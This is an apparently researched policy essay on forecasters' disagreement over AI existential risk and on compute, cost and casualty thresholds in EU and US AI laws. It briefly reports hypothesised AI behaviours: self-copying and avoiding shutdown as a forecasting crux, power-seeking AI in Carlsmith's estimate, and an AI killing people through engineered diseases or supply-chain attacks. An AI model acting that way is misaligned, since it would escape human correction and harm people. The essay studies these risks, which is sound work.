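Some forecasters on the teams argued that an AI would have little reason to spend resources killing the millions of people who live in very remote places. Others replied that an AI could try many methods, from engineered diseases to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. After four months, neither side had materially changed the other's views, according to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

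People who were better at predicting others' forecasts gave lower risks. For extinction from any cause by 2100, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports 0.4% among the best fifth of superforecasters on this measure and 7% among the worst fifth. For experts the figures were 1.1% and 32%. Someone with an unusually high estimate who assumes that others agree will score badly whatever the true risk, so the pattern doesn't establish that the people who understood everyone's arguments rejected the alarming ones. Hadshar also notes that superforecasters did better only at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

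The disagreement mattered less for some practical decisions. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. A superforecaster who put the risk at 0.38% could still think that too few people were working on it.

### Eight weeks with the other side

The institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer participants and more contact between them. It chose 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. For eight weeks they read, wrote and talked on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10%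 to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The concerned group seems to have given much more ground, 5 percentage points against 0.02. In odds, however, the two moved about equally. The sceptics multiplied their odds by 1.2 and the concerned divided theirs by 1.33. The ratio between the two groups' odds went from

$$\frac{1/3}{1/999}=333\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{1/4}{0.0012/0.9988}\approx 208$$

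Each group would have had to change its odds by a factor of about 18 to meet in the middle. The actual changes were small, and many participants did not attribute even those to arguments they had heard during the project.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even this was expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

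The sceptics and the concerned disagreed much less about the distant future. Both groups gave around a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years. Part of that agreement comes from the broader list of disasters. But the groups expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future at very different times, with median dates of 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics.

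### Percentages against odds

The best evidence that anchoring can affect these estimates comes from surveys of the public. The tournament's organisers asked 912 college graduates for the same probabilities in percentages. In a follow-up survey, they first showed respondents examples of probabilities, several of them tiny, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X".

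| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |
| extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |

The experiment changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so we can't tell which mattered more. The lower answers aren't obviously more accurate. Superforecasters put the chance of extinction from non-human causes alone, such as asteroids and volcanoes, at about 1 in 23,000, far above the public's 1 in 15 million for all causes combined. Most respondents probably had no number in mind and chose one that seemed normal for the question.

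*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post about the institute's plans for the tournament, notes that people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but overweight them once someone asks about them. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says that nobody knows how to elicit forecasts of such unlikely events. Polls that ask for percentages also vary a good deal. Rethink Priorities (2024) cites earlier work in which the American public's median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%.

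The follow-up did not include superforecasters or experts. Both groups had thought about the question for longer than the public had, and superforecasters are used to small probabilities, so the effect on them would presumably be smaller. But even a hundredth of the effect on the public would be a factor of 6,000, many times the gap between 0.38% and 3%.

### How the short-run forecasts turned out

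By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. AI had progressed faster than either group expected, and superforecasters were further off. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
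| score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four outcomes weren't independent, because fast progress in language models helped to cause all of them. If they had been independent, together they would favour the experts' picture of AI progress by about 65 to 1, the product of the four ratios. The Olympiad result alone favours the experts by less than 4 to 1.

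Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both had expected too much from green technology, for example. Most individual forecasters would have done at least as well by predicting that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or slow trends. The sceptics' assumption that the world changes slowly was therefore accurate in general but not for AI. The institute found no correlation between people's short-run accuracy and their estimates of existential risk.

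A superforecaster could have learned from the AI results without moving to the experts' 3%. During the tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%. In the survey, they put the risk of extinction at 1% if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. The corresponding figures for experts were 2% and 6%. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after such AI exists, so agreeing on an early date would have narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold.

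A newer panel of experts is no more pessimistic than the tournament's experts were. A survey that closed in June 2026 asked for the chance that AI will kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median expert put it at 2% if AI progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tournament's experts had said 12% without assuming rapid progress. The lower figures don't necessarily mean that experts became less worried, because about 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes such risks unusually seriously.

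The same survey asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Here superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts, at 70% to 62%, so they evidently don't dismiss all warnings about AI (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026).

### Why neither side moved

Anchoring could plausibly explain why forecasts in the tournament changed so little, because participants wrote down their own numbers before they met the other side. But many of them had also heard the arguments before, and people who already know an argument shouldn't change their forecasts when they hear it again. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving experts random starting figures, like those Tversky and Kahneman generated with a wheel.

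Karger and colleagues favour another psychological explanation. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. That pattern is weak evidence, because someone who expects the danger to come from AI far more advanced than today's would forecast the same way. The same people also overestimated how worried others were, which is stronger evidence for the explanation.

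Different worldviews explain more of the details. The sceptics started from the idea that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* summarises Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people must agree if they share priors and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions. These two groups didn't share priors, so they could both reason well and still disagree. The thousand-year forecasts fit this explanation, because the sceptics accepted that the risk was large over that longer period.

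The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments, often for good reason. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, for example, multiplied four probabilities to estimate the chance that AI systems seeking power do great damage, such as over $1 trillion, by 2070:

$$0.65\times 0.80\times 0.40\times 0.65\approx 0.14$$

If each factor were 0.2 lower, the product would be about 2%. The concerned group reversed the argument, saying that *survival* requires many things to go right. The institute had judged that both sides summarised each other well, but a commenter on its summary pointed out that the concerned group listed this argument first when describing its own position, while the sceptics' description of that position omitted the argument.

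Discounting can justify a low number, but 0.12% is very low. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is some chance *q* that the concerned group's whole way of thinking is right, in which case the risk is 20%. The sceptic's own estimate must then be at least 0.2*q*, so

$$q\le\frac{0.0012}{0.20}=0.6\%$$

After eight weeks with these experts, the median sceptic in effect gave them at most about a 1 in 170 chance of being right. Odds that low might be reasonable if the experts' view is treated as one more prediction of catastrophe, given the long history of false ones. They are harder to defend given that the sceptics' own group had just underestimated AI progress, although most of the evidence for that arrived after the project ended.

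Small changes in belief are also common when opponents in other fields work together. Of the researchers surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration will have answers in 2030. The participants stated in advance how much certain answers would change their estimates, so readers can then check whether anyone who keeps the same estimate had expected to change it.

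## Training-compute thresholds: 10^25 and 10^26 operations

A law on dangerous AI has to specify which models it covers, even if experts disagree for years about the probability of an AI catastrophe. The EU and several American governments do this mainly by training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's cut-off is 10^25 operations, and American rules have mostly used 10^26. Both figures entered official texts in the last three months of 2023, when the largest known training run had used about 5 × 10^25 operations. Leading models now take roughly 10^27.

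### Counting the operations

Developers can estimate training compute before they start. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, describe the usual shortcut. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the pieces of text, often parts of words, that the model trains on. For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. With *N* parameters and *D* tokens, the total is

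$$C\approx 6ND$$

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6\times(4.05\times10^{11})\times(1.56\times10^{13})\approx 3.8\times10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}$$

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and less than half the US one. A more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation needed for long texts gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, so the shortcut's estimate is only about 6% too low.

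Regulators can check such a figure against the hardware. Meta used 16,384 chips, each with a top speed of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in training usually reach 20 to 60% of their top speed. At 40%, the run would take

$$\frac{3.8\times10^{25}}{16{,}384\times10^{15}\times0.4}\approx 5.8\times10^{6}\ \text{seconds}\approx 67\ \text{days}$$

which fits the two to four months that large training runs normally last. When outsiders have to guess some of the inputs, the two methods can differ by up to a factor of two. That hardly matters for Llama, but it could decide whether a model near 10^25 is over the line.

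The rules for what to count can make a bigger difference. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations with the active parameters, a third of the EU's cut-off, and 6 × 10^25 with all of them, six times the cut-off. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the active parameters, which is sensible because the model doesn't perform the operations that the inactive ones would add.

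Other choices about what to count are harder. The EU's law includes computing used for fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and for generating artificial training data. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) wanted to count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1%. Companies have since put far more computing into the later stages of training, so excluding them would now miss much more. Erben and colleagues would count everything that directly contributes to adjusting the model's parameters. But if a company merged ten models that had each taken 10^25 operations, their method would count 10^25 operations for the merged model instead of 10^26. They concede that a company could use this to hide some of its computing.

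### Rounding up in Washington, rounding down in Brussels

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to give the government their plans, security measures and safety test results for any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". The threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data was 10^23.

The order does not explain how either figure was derived. It required the Commerce Department to write its own definition and update it regularly, and the two figures applied only until the department had written one. The White House seems to have regarded 10^26 as a placeholder. Markus Anderljung and colleagues had already used 10^26 that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*, as an example of a simple cut-off for models that might have dangerous abilities.

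EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if it took more than 10^25 operations to train. Its provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce any "systemic risk" it poses, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Algolia's *Article 52a*, a copy of an earlier draft, has the same figure and the same clause for amending it.

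According to Recital 111, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's abilities and risks. The Act contains no evidence that 10^25 meets this standard. The Commission explained at the time that the threshold covered the most advanced models available, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Erben and colleagues think the negotiators probably chose it for that reason.

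Anyone can roughly derive the 10^25 threshold from the compute used to train the leading models of late 2023. Those models used between about 2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 operations, and 10^25 is the nearest power of ten below that range. In effect, Europe rounded down to cover existing models, while the United States rounded up to 10^26, which would cover only the next generation.

Powers of ten are a coarse scale for compute thresholds. If the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, they take about 20 months to go from one power of ten to the next. Lawmakers could have written 3 × 10^25, but they would have had to explain a number like that.

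In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, converted both thresholds into dollars. He assumed that a chip performs 8 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour. A run of 10^25 operations then takes about 3.5 million chip-hours and costs $6.9 million, or $10.4 million after adding 50% for failures. A run of 10^26 costs ten times as much. Clark thought very few companies had spent $100 million on one training run, while many had spent more than $10 million, and he predicted that the EU would regulate far more companies than it had expected.

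### How 10^26 spread

| Rule or bill | Date | Cut-off | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | October 2023 | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | August 2024 | 10^26, plus a cost test | the governor vetoed it |
| Federal export rule for AI | January 2025 | 10^26 | the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | 10^26 | in force since January 2026 |
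| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | 10^26 | the governor signed it |

The California bills use both the order's figure and its unusual phrase, "integer or floating-point operations". Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also used the phrase in a federal bill of September 2025. This is good evidence that lawmakers copied the number rather than working it out independently.

The purpose of the 10^26 threshold changed as it spread. The executive order used it to determine who had to report to the government. The export rule used it to determine which models' parameters companies needed a licence to send abroad. SB 53 uses it to determine who must follow the state's AI safety rules, with heavier duties for companies above a revenue limit. The same threshold is unlikely to be best for all three purposes.

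Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could miss smaller ones that were just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same line. (The later law is much milder in other ways, so a badly placed line does less harm.)

The need for coordination partly justifies copying the threshold. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, both federal rules were gone, so California had no American rule in force to match, but its legislators could still reuse a definition that companies and their lawyers had understood for two years. New York had a better reason to choose 10^26, because a threshold different from California's would have made companies track both for little benefit. But the copying did not align American thresholds with Europe's. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, is above the European threshold and below the American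 one.

### A fixed line drifts in two directions

Suppose the largest training run grows by a factor of *g* each year, and better algorithms divide the computing needed for any given ability by *a* each year. After *t* years, a line that started at *L* would have to move to

$$L\,g^{t}\ \text{to keep its place relative to the largest run,}\qquad \frac{L}{a^{t}}\ \text{to keep catching the same ability}$$

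If the computing used in the largest training run grows fourfold each year, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run will be 1/64 the size of the largest run in three years. If algorithms need a third as much computing each year to reach a given ability, the computing required falls to 1/27 over the same period. Growth in training runs is a reason to raise the threshold, while more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it.

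The growth rate of the largest training runs is less certain than it used to be. Heim and Koessler put it at about fourfold a year since 2010. But EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, from December 2026, puts leading models at around 10^27 operations. From 5 × 10^25 at the end of 2023, that is twentyfold growth in three years, or about 2.7-fold a year. A figure rounded to the nearest power of ten could easily be off by a factor of three, so growth could have been anywhere from a little under twofold to fourfold a year. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms matches the 200% a year that later estimates gave in place of Cotra's 30%.

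| | End of 2023 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 | about 10^27 |
| EU line as a share of it | 1/5 | 1/100 |
| American line as a share of it | 2 | 1/10 |
| Computing that matches a 2023 model trained with 10^25 | 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

The EU would have to raise its threshold to 2 × 10^26 operations to keep covering only models within a factor of five of the largest. It would instead have to lower the threshold to 3.7 × 10^23 to keep covering every model at least as capable as the weakest one covered in 2023. These two thresholds differ by a factor of about 540.

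Whether a threshold should stay fixed or rise as models grow depends on its purpose. If models as capable as GPT-4 were dangerous in 2023, they may still be dangerous now that more people can afford to build them. If a regulator mainly wants to examine the newest capabilities before anyone else has them, only the largest models matter. Heim and Koessler add that there would also be reason to raise the threshold if experience shows some models to be harmless, or if society learns to defend itself.

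The AI Act supports both raising and lowering its training-compute threshold. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the threshold should rise as the largest training runs grow. But the recital gives "algorithmic improvements" as an example of a change that should lead to an adjustment, and better algorithms by themselves are a reason to lower the threshold.

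### How many models are over the line

The most careful forecast is in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). They first projected the total computing available for AI. Training compute in their database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while a separate analysis of chip supply and spending predicted 3.4-fold growth. They weighted the second figure three times as heavily, which gave 4.1-fold growth. They then assumed that companies would use 40% of this computing to train models for release, falling to 30% from 2027, and divided that share among large and small models in the same pattern as in 2017 to 2023.

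| | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025, from Epoch AI's data | about 30 | 2 |
| End of 2028, median forecast | 165 | 81 |
| End of 2028, 90% range | 103 to 306 | 45 to 148 |

Each year adds more models above 10^25 operations than the year before. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would only halve the median count projected for 2028, leaving more than twice as many models as were above 10^25 in April 2025.

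These are not forecasts of how many models the EU will regulate, because they count some models that are available only in China, some that generate only images or video, and some that came out before the EU's duties began in August 2025. But the database includes only notable models, which makes the estimates too low. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the weight on the two growth rates was subjective.

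Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, is the usual source for current counts. Second-hand reports of its figures from spring 2026 conflict, giving the number of models above the EU's 10^25 threshold as 12 in April and more than 30 in May. The lower total can't cover the same set of models as the count of about 30 from a year earlier, because a model that has passed the threshold stays above it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass 10^25 within months.

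### The case for counting operations

An advantage of training compute over other measures is that a company knows it before the model exists. Regulators can test a model's abilities only after it is trained, and count its users only after it is released. As the law firm Pinsent Masons explains, the AI Act relies on companies having to allocate compute to a large training run in advance. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues think that, about one to three weeks before the main run begins, a developer would usually be sure that it will pass the threshold.

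Heim and Koessler add that larger training runs generally produce more capable models, so a company can't easily stay below the threshold without giving up capability. They also argue that cloud providers can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the model's design, and that the duties fall mostly on rich companies because computing is expensive. Erben and colleagues make much the same case a year later, but the two works share an author, Lennart Heim, so their agreement counts for less.

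Both works recommend using the line as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. A filter can raise many false alarms without much harm if each one leads only to a form and a test. The EU's line does somewhat more than filter, because providers of models above it must also reduce risks and secure their models. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk but bears the burden of proof, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). An outdated line is therefore harder on companies in the EU than it would be if it only started an inquiry.

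### Objections and replies

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the purpose of such thresholds, since a poor proxy for risk can still be a useful first filter. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually. Their first point is good, but their answer on obsolescence depends on regulators updating the thresholds, which they recommend but which neither the EU nor the American states have yet done.

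Small models can also be highly capable. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest freely available models when it came out, and Erben and colleagues cite it as an example of algorithms reducing the need for computing. Companies can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. If the large model stays fixed, Erben and colleagues would count the computing used to run it but not to train it. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) among the developments that undermine the thresholds.

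The European Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But officials must first notice the model and examine it, and LexisNexis describes the Commission as under-resourced. Unless officials are likely to notice such models, the power to designate them is a weak substitute for a well-placed threshold. In New York, the version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered distilled models separately.

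A third objection is that training compute leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers. OpenAI's o1 and later models do better on hard problems when they have longer to work on them. A copy of a model that gets an hour for a task may be much more capable than a copy that gets one second, though both have the same training compute. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^26.

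The EU's total partly accounts for this, because it includes the further training through which models learn to use extra time. A compute threshold can't solve the rest of the problem well, and Erben and colleagues list it among the limitations. Heim and Koessler suggest adding other measures, such as tests of ability or the number of users, once training compute becomes a worse guide. Those measures become available too late to serve as a first filter, so they would have to supplement the threshold.

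### Ways to move a line

A relative threshold would move automatically with the largest known training run. Erben and colleagues suggest, for example, covering every model within a factor of ten of that run. Kumar and Manning estimate that this would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028, with a 90% range of 6 to 35. The median falls within the 10 to 20 leading models that Erben and colleagues think regulators should examine.

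If the largest run is now about 10^27 operations, such a rule would set the threshold at 10^26, the figure the American states use. Three years ago it would have set the threshold at 5 × 10^24, half the EU's figure. So 10^26 is a reasonable threshold for the frontier today, although the people who chose it in 2023 could hardly have known that it would be.

Relative thresholds, however, lose much of the predictability that makes compute attractive. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations while the largest run is 10^27, so the model is covered. If a rival then finishes a run of 4 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 4 × 10^26 and the first model drops out, though it is no safer than before. Companies also rarely publish their training compute, so a developer might not know where the threshold was. Erben and colleagues propose using the trend across several leading models, so that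 a single giant run would move the threshold less. A regulator could also publish the threshold once a year.

Scheduled reviews keep a fixed number but require someone to look at it again. Erben and colleagues recommend a review twice a year, covering how many models exceed the threshold, what new models can do and how much algorithms have improved. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model, but legislators would still have to change the law.

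The European Commission can change the thresholds without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall" amend them by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. The law firm Pinsent Masons reads this as a legal duty to update the thresholds, but the duty applies only "when necessary", and the Commission decides when that is.

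### Two years of requests to Brussels

In January 2025, before the rules had begun to apply, France asked the Commission to update the threshold by 2 August that year (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, asked for 10^26. By July, Germany also wanted a higher threshold, to ease the burden on European companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption.

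Erben and colleagues, writing for the Commission's research centre, also recommended a threshold of 10^26 operations. They thought the existing threshold would cover too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. The study was independent advice and did not bind the Commission.

The Commission said it would brief governments that September. In February 2026, it listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April it had still not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to.

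The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act on 8 July. This would have been an easy occasion to change the threshold, but the Commission had preferred to keep it separate from its wider simplification of digital rules. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. The Commission does not appear to have used its power to change the threshold since then. Even if it adopted a delegated act this month, the normal objection period would last until March 2027.

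The figure matters more now than it did during the first requests because, since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

Anchoring doesn't fully explain this. NICE's range stayed the same for two decades partly because NICE and the government could each leave the decision to the other, whereas the AI Act clearly gives the job to the Commission. The Commission also has some reason to wait, since companies have prepared for 10^25. Bertuzzi describes the issue as a test of how to combine adaptability with legal predictability. Some evidence favours a higher threshold, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. A single move to 10^26 would offset only 20 months of growth in the largest training runs if their compute grows fourfold a year, or 28 months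 if it grows 2.7-fold.

These are good reasons to think carefully about the new number, or to adopt a rule for moving it, but weaker reasons to go nearly two years without a decision. The original figure was based on the most advanced models of 2023, which newer models overtook long ago. If the Commission now thinks 10^25 is right because of what models trained with that much compute can do, it could keep the number and publish that reasoning.

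Officials have also derived a new threshold from 10^25. In 2025 the EU's AI Office outlined a rule for companies that modify somebody else's model, with a cut-off that Pinsent Masons describes as a third of 10^25. A company whose modification uses more computing than that would have the same duties as the maker of a large model. The AI Office knew of no modification that big at the time. When the Commission changes the original threshold, it will also need to reconsider the figures derived from it.

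### A 10^25 line for the United States

While European governments were asking for a higher threshold, the EU's number appeared in a draft US federal AI safety bill. Anthropic had shared the draft with some congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October 2026. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), the draft classed models above 10^25 operations as frontier systems. On 17 October, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked on X, "Is 10²⁵ FLOPs Still the Frontier?" He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for companies that were really at the frontier, but that as written it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

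Safety advocates, by contrast, attacked the draft as too weak, for reasons that had little to do with its compute threshold. A low threshold does little for safety if the duties it triggers are weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model.

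Anthropic's head of federal affairs answered that the draft only put the company's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, was not reassured and thought it a bad sign that the company would offer such a text as a "template or anchor". The history of 10^26 gives that worry some support, because the White House meant the figure as a placeholder and it is now in the laws of two states. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic had said by 20 October that it would revise the draft.

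Sacks repeated his objection on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive appealed for federal legislation. He is right that 10^25 no longer marks the frontier, which is about a hundred times higher. His prediction about Silicon Valley is more doubtful, because most start-ups adapt existing models instead of training their own, and in 2025 the AI Office knew of no adaptation that used even a third of 10^25 operations. Many start-ups could afford a run of 10^25 operations if the price of computing has halved every two years, which would have cut Clark's figure of $10.4 million to about $4 million.

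A line at 10^25 would let companies that sell on both sides of the Atlantic use a single definition, but they would lose that advantage if the Commission then moved to 10^26. Using 10^26 in the American bill would answer most of Sacks's objection for now. At recent growth rates, though, the largest runs will reach a hundred times that line too between August 2028 and April 2029.

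## Money, casualty and capability cut-offs in AI laws and company policies

AI laws seldom use training compute as their only test. American legislators have combined it with the cost of the training run, the developer's revenue or spending, and the number of people a disaster would kill. AI companies have also set their own cut-offs, in policies that state how capable a model can become before it needs stronger safeguards. A company can change its policy quickly, and it has the most reason to do so when a new model is about to reach a cut-off.

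### The $100 million training run

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. The first draft had no cost threshold. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, added one during 2024 to reassure start-ups that the bill would not apply to them.

At first the two tests drew almost the same line. By Jack Clark's estimate of March 2024, a run of 10^26 operations cost about $104 million, including an allowance for failures. But a line in dollars moves whenever the price of computing does:

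$$\text{operations needed to reach the line}=\frac{\text{line in dollars}}{\text{price of one operation}}$$

If that price halves every two years, Clark's run would have cost about $46 million by July 2026, and a run would have needed 2.2 × 10^26 operations to cost $100 million. SB 1047 would have made the drift slightly worse, because it raised the $100 million threshold each year with consumer prices, which were rising while computing got cheaper. After four years of 3% inflation, the threshold would have been $113 million, or 4.3 × 10^26 operations.

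A cost cut-off may suit a legislator who mainly wants to spare small companies, but it is a poor guide to what a model can do. DeepSeek's V3 model is highly capable, yet the company put the cost of its final training run at about $5.6 million.

The $100 million threshold appeared again in July 2026 in the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that would require companies to be able to shut down their AI systems. It applies to systems whose computing would cost more than $100 million "at the prevailing market price". SB 1047 specified the price at the start of training, but the new bill doesn't give a date. PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation, takes the test to mean what the computing "would have cost", which suggests the price when the developer used it. If officials used the current price instead, the law could stop covering a model a few years after its release just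 because computing had become cheaper.

The bill gives no reason for choosing $100 million, but the figure is provisional. The Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, would have to update the coverage rules within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The White House also planned to update the 10^26 placeholder in its 2023 order, but it set no deadline, and the number stayed in use after that order ended.

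### More than 50 people, or more than $1 billion

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, dropped the cost test. Its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and it defines a catastrophic risk by the deaths, injuries and damage that a single incident could cause. New York's RAISE Act originally used different figures.

| Law or bill | Test of size, besides 10^26 operations | People harmed | Damage |
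|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | training cost above $100 million | "mass casualties" | $500 million |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | over $100 million spent on training frontier models | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion |
| SB 53 (2025) | revenue above $500 million a year | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill, 2026) | training cost above $100 million and $500 million a year in revenue from the system; no test in operations | 10 killed | $100 million |
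| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026) | over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | more than 50 killed or seriously injured | more than $1 billion |

Legislators fairly consistently explained the size thresholds as a way to keep duties off small companies. In SB 53's findings, they acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks too, which might require further legislation. They gave no basis in any of these texts for the casualty figures of 10, 50 and 100.

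Dividing the damage cut-off by the casualty cut-off is one way to check whether the two were derived from a value per life. The result is $20 million per person killed or seriously injured in SB 53, and $10 million per person in both the original RAISE Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, although the latter counts only deaths. These figures are plausible in size, since the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $13.7 million in 2024. But a law based on such a value would be unlikely to give a serious injury the same weight as a death. It is more likely that somebody picked two round numbers.

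New York's casualty cut-off then dropped from 100 people to "more than 50 people" without any new analysis of disasters. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it to follow California's more closely, and the amended act has California's revenue and casualty cut-offs. Matching them lets a developer write one safety plan for both states. That was reason enough to halve a cut-off, though it would not have justified halving a considered estimate of where a catastrophe begins.

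*Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) counts Illinois as the third state with such a law. The figures may spread further by design, because OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the three states' laws into federal law and then stop states from passing their own. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) calls this plan "reverse federalism".

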